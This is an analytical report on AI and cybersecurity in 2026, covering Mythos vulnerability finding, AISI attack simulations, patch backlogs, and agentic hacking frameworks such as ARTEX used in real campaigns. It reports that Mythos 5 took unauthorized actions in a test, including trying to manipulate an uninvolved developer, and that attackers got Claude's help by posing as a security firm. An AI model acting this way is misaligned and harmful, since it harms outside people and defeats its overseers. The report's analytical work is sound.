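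In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but was suspicious of the early figures. He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw protects users, but it doesn't explain why Garrity found 421 patched flaws listed on the dashboard when the ledger showed 202.

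Anthropic said its low count of patches probably missed some, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, but that maintainers were also overloaded and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Its business customers, using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually need a volunteer and a coordinated disclosure. The number of people available to make repairs limited the benefit of Mythos more than the model's skill did.

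### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos could carry out an intrusion in addition to finding flaws. The first of two kinds of test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* required a model to break into a single prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

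The second kind was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It had about 20 machines in four sections, and a complete takeover required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model began with access to the network. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

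AISI then received a newer version of Mythos. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten, but with so few attempts, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if both versions were equally capable. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had finished it before.

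Neither simulated network had defenders or the security software that many companies run, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The tests show high success against weak targets with much less skilled labor. They may understate what a determined attacker could achieve against such targets, because AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and the models were still making progress at that limit.

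### The patch wave

Each patch a software maker publishes creates work for everyone who runs the software. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, warned organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI quickly uncovers large numbers of hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. He expected it to force companies to deal with maintenance they had put off for years. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* summarized the advice as overhauling update processes or risking being overwhelmed. According to CyberScoop, a joint report from three security organizations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, also judged that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

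Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small IT team can test and install 20 patches a month and normally receives 15. If 75 arrive each month instead, the backlog grows by 55 a month and reaches 330 after half a year. That fivefold increase is plausible for some suppliers, since Anthropic said that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times its usual number of patches. The team can install the most urgent patches first, but it may misidentify them because severity labels can be unreliable, as the disagreement between Claude and the maintainers shows.

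Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. On 29 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. Firefox is open source, so a fix appears in its public code before the update reaches users. The model did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A burst of fixes can therefore put users at risk until the updates reach them.

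This makes defenses that do not depend on patches more valuable. New Zealand's NCSC told network defenders in *Frontier AI* (2026) that effective security controls remained their best protection as new flaws kept appearing. Anthropic likewise recommended requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs, because these help whether or not a patch arrives in time.

### Who was left out

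The argument for restricting release was that it gave software makers time to fix bugs. The main objection was that most defenders got no such time. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organizations had. Others had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

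Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depended on, and it estimated that a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. This answers part of the objection, because a small clinic that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's repairs without having access to Mythos. But this choice of partners does little for a small company whose own programs have flaws. Open-source maintainers could apply for access from the start, but those already short of time needed help with repairs more than they needed additional bug reports.

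Defenders who relied on a hosted model also risked having the provider cut off their access, which could not happen with a downloaded copy of Metasploit or AFL. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved users, along with Fable 5, a public version that blocked security work with offensive uses. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 three days later, after the US government used its export control powers to order a halt to all access to both models. By late August Mythos 5 was in use again.

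### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, but by AISI's tests OpenAI already had one. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable at finding vulnerabilities and that, unlike Mythos, it was generally available. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, a figure AISI later gave as three of ten. According to The Decoder, AISI saw these abilities as a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and working independently. If that is right, any company that builds a better general model will also get a better hacking model, even without trying to.

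OpenAI, by contrast, sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and vetted security researchers and organizations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, Axios reported. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites skeptics who took the models' similar scores on AISI's tests as a reason to doubt Anthropic's alarm. But those tests measure what a model can do, and a company that hosts a model can still refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

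The maker of an open-weight model cannot control who uses it, because anyone can download its parameters and run it privately. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the maker cannot recall it. In late June, the Lawfare newsletter writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that freely available models had closed the gap with restricted ones, so restricting a model could no longer keep its abilities from attackers.

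In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Both Opus models predate Mythos. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which got less far.

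Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, between mid-March and mid-April, around when Mythos was announced. The same lag, counted from the announcement, would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos between 7 October and 7 November. The estimate combines scores from several tests, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos at every stage of an attack, and AISI had warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made. Even so, roughly half a year is the best available figure for how long the restricted release kept this ability from people without a company's approval.

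Large software makers used that time well. Mozilla's 271 repairs are the clearest example, though nobody has measured how many attacks they prevented. Open-source projects benefited much less. On 2 November, about 28,000 of Anthropic's candidate bugs had not gone through outside review or reached a maintainer. Reviewers had confirmed about 4,100 more that Anthropic had not yet reported, though maintainers may have already known about some of them. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same bugs while the queue grew.

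The number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 when Garrity wrote to 629 in November, or about 100 a month. At that pace, patching the flaws already reported would take more than three years. Some are not worth patching, and automated repair could speed up the rest, but restricting the release for longer would have helped only if maintainers had also received more people or money.

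### Access at the end of 2026

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Anthropic also put Mythos 5 inside security products that return a list of flaws or a suggested patch. Customers cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes it much harder to ask for an exploit.

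On 6 October, Anthropic opened direct access to three groups, one day before the earliest date in that estimate for an open-weight equivalent. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Organizations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | No default limit | Two days |
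| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late because of demand |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Applicants need a paid account and must prove their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps records of their use to check for misuse. A small testing firm without recognized credentials can qualify for the Red Team tier with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These rules largely resolve the complaint that small defenders cannot get access, but they came six months after the first partners gained access, too late to help small defenders during most of the head start.

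### How far the comparison with SATAN goes

Copies of SATAN had reached intruders before its public release. Controlled distribution works better for Mythos because the model runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. A customer of Shellter passed on a copy of that program, but a dishonest Mythos customer can only misuse the model, with no copy to pass on. Restricting access this way can keep one model from leaking, but it doesn't affect what other developers publish.

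Fixes already existed for the weaknesses SATAN found, but when Mythos finds a new flaw, no fix exists until a maintainer writes one. A public release in April would therefore have let attackers search for flaws that users had no way to patch. Intruders in 1995 also had better tools than SATAN. By contrast, no AI model before Mythos had finished AISI's simulated attack, although skilled people could have done it in a few days.

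SATAN also scanned only what its user told it to scan. By contrast, when AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at two simulated networks in July 2026, it found 19 unauthorized actions across ten of the attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In one case Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test.

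## ARTEX and the open AI hacking frameworks of 2026

In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos, Anthropic reported that Chinese government hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the hackers picked the targets and then did at most 20 minutes of work in key phases, while Claude worked for several hours. They had persuaded Claude to help by posing as a security company testing defenses. Anthropic said the group went after about thirty organizations and got into a small number of them.

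Anthropic warned that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A month later, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* still described fully autonomous attacks as out of reach, because attackers needed specialized tools, human operators or a way around a model's safeguards.

By the summer of 2026, some attackers were using free software to run campaigns with very little human help. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts one that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described on 30 July 2026. The operator sent one instruction over the messaging service Telegram and left. The agent, which combined a DeepSeek model with a free agent program, ranked possible targets by how severe their flaws were and how widely the software was used. It also accidentally exposed its working folder to the internet, which is how researchers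 learned so much about it.

### ARTEX from release to withdrawal

ARTEX is an AI hacking framework, meaning software that lets language models plan and carry out an intrusion with little human direction. A programmer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorized security testing.

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes how ARTEX works. The user names a target and an objective, and a planner agent splits the objective into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security tools and store their findings in a shared record, which the planner uses to decide what to try next. Metasploit users had to make that decision themselves, so a novice whose exploit failed could easily get stuck. When an attempt fails in ARTEX, the failure is recorded and the planner can try another approach or another machine.

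ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the user has to connect one. It works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice to potential victims dated 13 November. Attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were capable and cheap and had no apparent safeguards against this kind of work. No provider can cut off an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine. Open-weight models were half a year behind the best closed models, but that did not stop these campaigns.

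The FBI dates the first malicious use of ARTEX to August at the latest, within weeks of its release. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that stole data from South Korean financial institutions. According to the FBI, the thieves took personal information about some 67,000 people. Autumn-27 removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October.

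According to Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Autumn-27 said in a statement that the attacks were "entirely counter to my original intent" and that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no more updates. Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX. The FBI also lists modified copies, archived code, versions adapted for other languages and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

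ARTEX was withdrawn about ten weeks after its release, but by then removing the original could do little to limit its use. Nine days later, on 17 October, an espionage group began using ARTEX in a campaign against more than 200 organizations. The group may have had its copy for weeks, but it could also have downloaded one that day.

### Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI

Attackers had other free frameworks besides ARTEX. Cox notes that Google's threat intelligence team had seen hackers using Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, which also use cooperating agents. PentAGI has a web page that shows its user a diagram of the attack as it grows. Cisco Talos also lists HexStrike AI, which connects to programming assistants, and Hephaestus, which users control through Telegram.

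The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and had removed it from GitHub by the end of November because attackers were using it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The security company Kaspersky had found it in attacks on educational organizations in Africa and Latin America, where intruders went from studying a network to controlling all of it. A notice on the project's page had told users to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. More than 1,300 people had copied the project on GitHub before ThreatBook removed it, and some of the copies stayed online.

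So two owners who wanted to stop the misuse of their tools could do no more than stop distributing them. Attackers who lost access to cracked Cobalt Strike had been able to switch to Sliver and other tools, and users of the AI frameworks had at least as many substitutes.

Several organizations have tried to estimate how widely people use the frameworks by searching the internet for their control pages, or consoles. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), from the search company Censys, reported 1,465 computers with an exposed ARTEX console on 5 November. The FBI's figure for early November is more than 1,600. Cisco Talos found over 700 installations of PentAGI. On 30 November, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the monitoring organization Shadowserver had counted about 4,200 exposed AI hacking tools.

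These figures don't measure the number of attackers, because an exposed console may belong to a criminal, an authorized tester or a student who installed ARTEX after reading about it. Careful users of every kind hide their consoles, and the FBI thinks the total number of installations is probably much higher. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said that the number of AI agents it could reach over the internet had "almost doubled" since October. That is reasonable evidence of growing use, although the publicity about ARTEX must have attracted curious people as well as criminals.

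### How many targets the attackers got into

The campaign that began on 17 October has the largest published count of targets. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company has tracked since 2021. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defense and semiconductor firms. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike could follow the campaign because the group's ARTEX controller sometimes exposed its tools, target lists and records of the agents' work.

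CrowdStrike has given two very different figures for the number of victims. Its written report confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organizations after breaking in, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). But the company told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were either confirmed compromises or showed what it rated as moderate evidence of a successful intrusion (*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, 2026). The success rate could therefore be under 5% or about 70%.

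The two counts probably use different standards. At the nine organizations, the attackers installed malware, explored the network and tried stolen or guessed passwords. The larger count may include organizations where they got into a single web server and did nothing more that CrowdStrike could see. Kapko's headline calls all 140 organizations compromised, which is more than "moderate confidence" supports. Bot Mutiny, which summarizes a press account, adds that neither that account nor CrowdStrike's report cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

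Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) examined a smaller campaign that used Cairn in August and September. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organizations. Unit 42 found unauthorized access or data retrieval at 10 of them. It could not match every operation to a target, so the number of failed operations is unknown.

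Some of the intrusions were serious. Logs at an American teachers' union recorded access to more than a million member records, though Unit 42 couldn't establish that the attackers had copied them all. The attackers also overwrote a document in a live ballot at an industry standards organization.

The security company GMO confirmed on 19 October that attackers had used ARTEX against Japanese firms. It identified about 20 targets linked to one system. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) adds that eight companies had disclosed leaks in September or October. The two counts may not cover the same companies, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

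| Source | What it counted | Figure | Successful intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Organizations targeted by Vapor Panda | More than 200 | 9 confirmed with later activity; about 140 confirmed or judged likely |
| Unit 42 | Organizations targeted with Cairn | At least 19 | Access or data retrieval at 10 |
| EconoTimes, on GMO | Targets linked to one system in the Japanese attacks | About 20 | Not published |
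| FBI | Time from first targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours in some intrusions | Not published |
| Lake, for Censys | Computers with an exposed ARTEX console | 1,465 | Not counted |

Nobody has published the share of targets compromised with ARTEX overall, or with AI hacking frameworks in general. CrowdStrike also has not said how many organizations Vapor Panda would normally enter in 11 days of working by hand, so even an agreed success rate would not be enough to work out how much ARTEX added. The company thinks the tool let a small team pursue more targets at once but did not change the group's purpose.

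The cases investigators can study are also not a random sample. Vapor Panda left its controller exposed, and a more careful group might never have appeared in the figures. Attackers who fail at the first step rarely prompt an investigation.

Better figures may eventually come from the frameworks' own records. The organizers of the National Security Agency's training contest found it too disruptive to log every attempt, but Cairn and ARTEX keep records as they work, so a complete set from one controller would include failures as well as successes. Investigators who hold such records could publish the totals without naming the victims.

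### Many chances against one organization

Even the 70% figure, if it were right, would not establish that ARTEX can beat well-defended systems. A foreign ministry has many computers facing the internet, and an intruder needs to get into only one. If each has a chance *p* of letting the attacker in and the attacker tries *n* of them, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the first section's invented example, 3% of systems were weak and *p* was about 1.6%. The table uses this value for an attacker who tries different numbers of systems at the same organization, then shows the same calculation with half as many weak systems.

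| Systems tried at one organization | Chance of getting in, 3% weak | Chance of getting in, 1.5% weak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 4% |
| 50 | 55% | 35% |
| 200 | 96% | 82% |

An attacker who tries 200 systems instead of five gets into almost every organization, even with no better technique. Halving the number of weak systems halves the risk from someone who tries five, but an attacker who tries 200 still usually succeeds. The calculation treats the systems as independent, but an organization that neglects one is more likely to neglect others. The real success rate would therefore rise less steeply with the number of systems tried, since some organizations have no weak systems.

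The FBI's description of ARTEX fits this pattern. The FBI says the tool is especially good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organization's main applications, such as supplier portals, old services and employee apps. A human intruder paid by the hour might not bother with these.

Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Kapko that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Over 11 days without a break, those rates would come to about 53 and nearly 2,000 commands for each of 200 targets. The ARTEX figure is an upper estimate because it assumes that the peak rate never dropped, and many of an agent's commands are presumably wasted. Even so, a person limited to 53 commands per target would have to give up on most of each target's systems.

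Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, according to The Hacker News. That is 14 times the limit AISI set per run in its tests of Mythos, so an attacker with a cheap model and no budget limit might achieve more than those tests showed.

### Faster, cheaper and more persistent

On 24 November the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

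Most of the investigations support this. Unit 42 attributed the Cairn intrusions to weak or default passwords, ways around login checks and cloud services left open to the internet. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked other campaigns for Unit 42 and found attackers using standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September, all of which began with a vulnerable web application. In one, an agent issued about 800 different commands in 140 minutes. Meyers told ABC News in *What is ARTEX* (2026) that the frameworks had not produced new kinds of vulnerability or exploit.

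Italy's national response team found that agents linked even low-impact vulnerabilities into complex chains of attack and wrote malicious code on the spot to get past security software, according to The Hacker News. An administrator with too many patches to install would sensibly leave low-impact flaws until last. If agents can routinely combine several of these flaws into a break-in, a system that seemed reasonably well maintained may be vulnerable. The team did not say how often this happened.

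The ransomware attack in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* used no novel zero-day, but it was unusually fast. The attacker set the goals and made the important decisions, and AI agents did the rest in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimated that several teams of human testers would need about two weeks to do the same. Unit 42 learned about the use of AI partly from the attacker, who described it during ransom negotiations and had also ordered an 80-page report on the victim's security.

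In August, Unit 42 had warned that AI models had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, as CyberScoop reported. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells defenses and profits from alarm, but its claim is compatible with the NCSC's finding that the methods are familiar. Familiar attacks can tip the balance toward attackers if they become much cheaper and defense does not. Defenders know what to do about these methods, but they may not have the staff to do it everywhere. The many attempts that agents can make are most dangerous to organizations with a few neglected systems.

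It is less clear whether ARTEX has created many new attackers. The FBI believes it lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, and Meyers told ABC News that "now you only need the intent." Yet most of the users investigators have described weren't beginners. Vapor Panda had years of experience. Unit 42 thought one person or a small group was behind the Cairn campaign and judged with moderate confidence that it was gathering intelligence connected to China. Cisco Talos mainly saw criminals after money and groups linked to China.

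Beginners could be missing from this record for the same reason they were missing from the Metasploit decoys. A company like CrowdStrike is unlikely to investigate a beginner's break-in at a local shop, and the shop may never discover it. The published cases are good evidence that ARTEX helps skilled groups attack more organizations, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps beginners.

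The best sign that successful attacks increased comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The regulator had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Unlike sensor data, these reports describe intrusions that succeeded, and GMO found that attackers were using ARTEX against Japanese companies at the time.

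Many of the breaches reported in Japan are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published how many did. One break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports. In an attack on ConnectWise's backup service, which Microsoft attributed to another Chinese group using ARTEX, the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Without the number of attempts, it's impossible to tell from the Japanese reports whether the success rate rose or attackers tried more often.

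CrowdStrike's count of attacks by AI agents also rose, from roughly 45 in September to 126 by 30 October. Part of the increase may reflect better recognition, since CrowdStrike's analysts knew what to look for after the company published its first report on ARTEX in early October.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek. The warning adds to the evidence that attackers are choosing important targets, but its list of sectors doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that ARTEX users had also broken into Barracuda, a security company, in November. The breach is embarrassing for Barracuda, but security companies can have neglected servers too.

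### Noisy attacks and the time to respond

An agent that makes thousands of attempts leaves a lot of evidence. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy and likely to trigger alerts. Agents also leave traces that people usually don't, such as neatly formatted notes passed between sessions and scripts with section headings and comments explaining the reasoning. Many attackers now run the same few frameworks, which makes the tools easier to recognize.

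On 4 December, Jungco (2026) reported in *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* that researchers had found security weaknesses in ARTEX itself. SATAN had a similar problem in 1995, when its first version exposed the administrators who ran it. The weaknesses in ARTEX may put intruders at risk too, but they also endanger authorized testers whose copies hold details of their clients' networks.

The alerts that an automated attack sets off help defenders only if someone reads them in time. If an intrusion begins at eight in the evening and takes three hours, staff who read their alerts at nine the next morning will find a complete record of an attack that has already succeeded. A human intruder who needed two weeks would have set off fewer alerts, but the staff would have had ten working days to notice one.

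For this reason, recent advice stresses containment as much as detection. Cisco Talos warns that people may be unable to identify, assess and react to these attacks fast enough, and recommends a practiced response plan and using AI in defense. Unit 42 recommends automatic responses that cancel stolen logins, end active sessions and isolate affected accounts all at once, since an agent that loses one route can quickly use another. But false alarms will sometimes cause an automatic system to lock out a doctor or stop a factory line, and small organizations have the least expertise to tune it.

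Older precautions still stopped some steps of these attacks. In the ten-hour ransomware attack, the intruders tried to plant hidden access in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but rules against unapproved changes to those files blocked them. The FBI's notice also describes security software blocking attempts to reach the servers that manage a network's logins. Neither control relied on recognizing ARTEX or on anyone reacting within minutes, so both would work equally well against an attacker using Cairn or no framework. But the ransomware attackers had taken the company's administrative passwords before the rules blocked them.

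Organizations that can't contain an intrusion usually hire a company to do it, and by mid-November those companies were running short of people. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relays an NBC News report that firms had turned away some organizations seeking emergency help. Two weeks earlier, Meyers had said that CrowdStrike was "scrambling" because it was seeing so many attackers with AI agents.

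This shortage makes each successful attack more harmful, because the intruder has longer to copy data or lock files while the victim looks for help. It probably affects small organizations most, since many large ones pay in advance for a guaranteed response. Responders can automate some of the work, but someone still has to decide which systems a hospital can safely switch off, and agents have increased the number of hospitals that may need that decision on the same night.

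## Long-run measures of attack and defense

The attacks of autumn 2026 are too recent to show a lasting change, but security companies have published figures on break-ins that cover part of the period when the earlier tools spread. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the latest yearly report from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates intrusions. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) announces another yearly report, which combines the telephone company's own cases with data from law enforcement and other investigators. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (Coveware by Veeam, 2026) covers cases handled by Coveware, which advises ransomware victims and negotiates with the gangs. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) collects older figures from Mandiant and Google, and *Verizon DBIR* (Infosecurity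 Magazine) gives Verizon's figure for the previous year.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time an intruder stays undetected | More than 400 days (2011) | 14 days (2025) | Healey and Jain; Kutscher |
| Mean time to exploit a vulnerability | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2026 edition) | Healey and Jain; Kutscher |
| Share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | 20% (2025 edition) | 31% (2026 edition) | Infosecurity Magazine; Verizon |
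| Share of ransomware victims who paid | 77% (2019) | 23% (early 2026) | Coveware by Veeam |

Each row has more than one plausible reading, though the first and last seem to favor defenders and the middle two seem to favor attackers.

### How long intruders stay undetected

Mandiant reports the median number of days from an intruder's entry to detection in its cases. Healey and Jain found large declines in detection time in data from Verizon and SecureWorks as well, and a smaller one in IBM's.

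Better detection would shorten the median time that intruders stay hidden, but so would a change in who the intruders are. Spies try to stay hidden, while ransomware crews have to announce themselves to collect money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every spy stays hidden for 200 days and every ransomware crew reveals itself after five. If crews account for 40 of every 100 investigations, the median is 200 days. If they account for 60, the median falls to five days even though detection has not improved.

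Healey and Jain report that the decline remains after controlling for ransomware, so ransomware does not fully explain it. Victims have also become better at noticing intruders on their own. In 2025 the victim's own organization was the first to find evidence of an intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43% in 2024. Ransom notes cannot have produced that increase, because Mandiant does not count a message from the attacker as the victim's own discovery.

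The median stay rose from 11 days in the previous report to 14. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who hid in routers and similar network devices, which security software usually does not monitor. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, and one group of intrusions lasted nearly 400, far longer than the 90 days for which many organizations keep their logs. Better searching can also raise the median, because finding an intruder who has been inside for a year adds a long stay to the data, while intruders nobody finds are not counted.

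Short stays can also mean attackers work faster. Many criminals break in and hand their access to another group. According to Kutscher, the median time before that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An ARTEX user who stole a company's data in three hours and demanded money the same evening would appear in this series as an unusually quick detection.

### Time to exploitation

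Google's estimate of the average time attackers took to exploit a new vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018 to five days in 2023. Google's latest estimate is negative because attackers often exploited vulnerabilities before a patch existed. Kutscher concludes that exploitation before a patch is now routine.

The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most flaws are not zero-days. If attackers exploited eight flaws ten days after the patch and two flaws 75 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, even though owners had ten days to patch most of the flaws. The actual share of zero-days is much higher than the 20% in this example. Google found that they made up about 62% of exploited vulnerabilities in 2020 and 70% in 2023. But better detection would also increase that share, because defenders only learn of a zero-day when they catch somebody using it.

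Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws. If Google groups flaws by the year they became public, a first attack in 2021 on a flaw from 2018 raises the 2018 average, but the 2025 average doesn't yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit in 2028.

Healey and Jain interpret faster exploitation as a good sign, because companies may be patching sooner and forcing attackers to hurry. They cite Cobalt, a security-testing company whose clients took a median of 112 days to fix serious flaws in 2017 and 37 days in 2024. In Verizon's newer data, however, patching slowed. *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), by Tenable, which contributes to the Verizon report, says that the median time to patch rose from 32 days, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) puts the increase at almost two weeks. Cobalt's clients pay to have their weaknesses found, so they are probably more diligent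 than most companies. The repair curves from Kenna and Cyentia also differed widely between products.

If attackers start exploiting a vulnerability within days and the typical organization takes six weeks to patch it, unpatched systems are in more danger than they were in 2018, regardless of why attackers sped up. The increase in zero-days is the only part of this series that applies directly to hard targets, which keep their patches up to date.

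### How breaches begin

In breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen logins as the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). This was a first in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Mandiant's figure for 2025 was almost identical to Verizon's, at 32%, but exploits had led Mandiant's list for six years in a row.

The share of breaches that begin with an exploit can rise without more break-ins through vulnerabilities. If 20 of 100 breaches began with an exploit, the share would reach 31% if that number rose to 36 and the other 80 breaches stayed the same. It would also reach 31% if the number stayed at 20 and the other breaches fell to 44. Attackers would have gained in the first case and defenders in the second.

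Healey and Jain lean toward the second interpretation. They had already seen a shift toward exploits in Verizon's 2025 edition and counted it as progress, reasoning that attackers who can no longer log in with a stolen password have to hack their way in. This assumes that exploiting a flaw is harder, but Metasploit made it easy for many known flaws in 2003, and an agent that tries one exploit after another makes it easier still. According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's researchers blamed the latest rise more on organizations' growing inability to keep up with patches than on attackers' use of AI.

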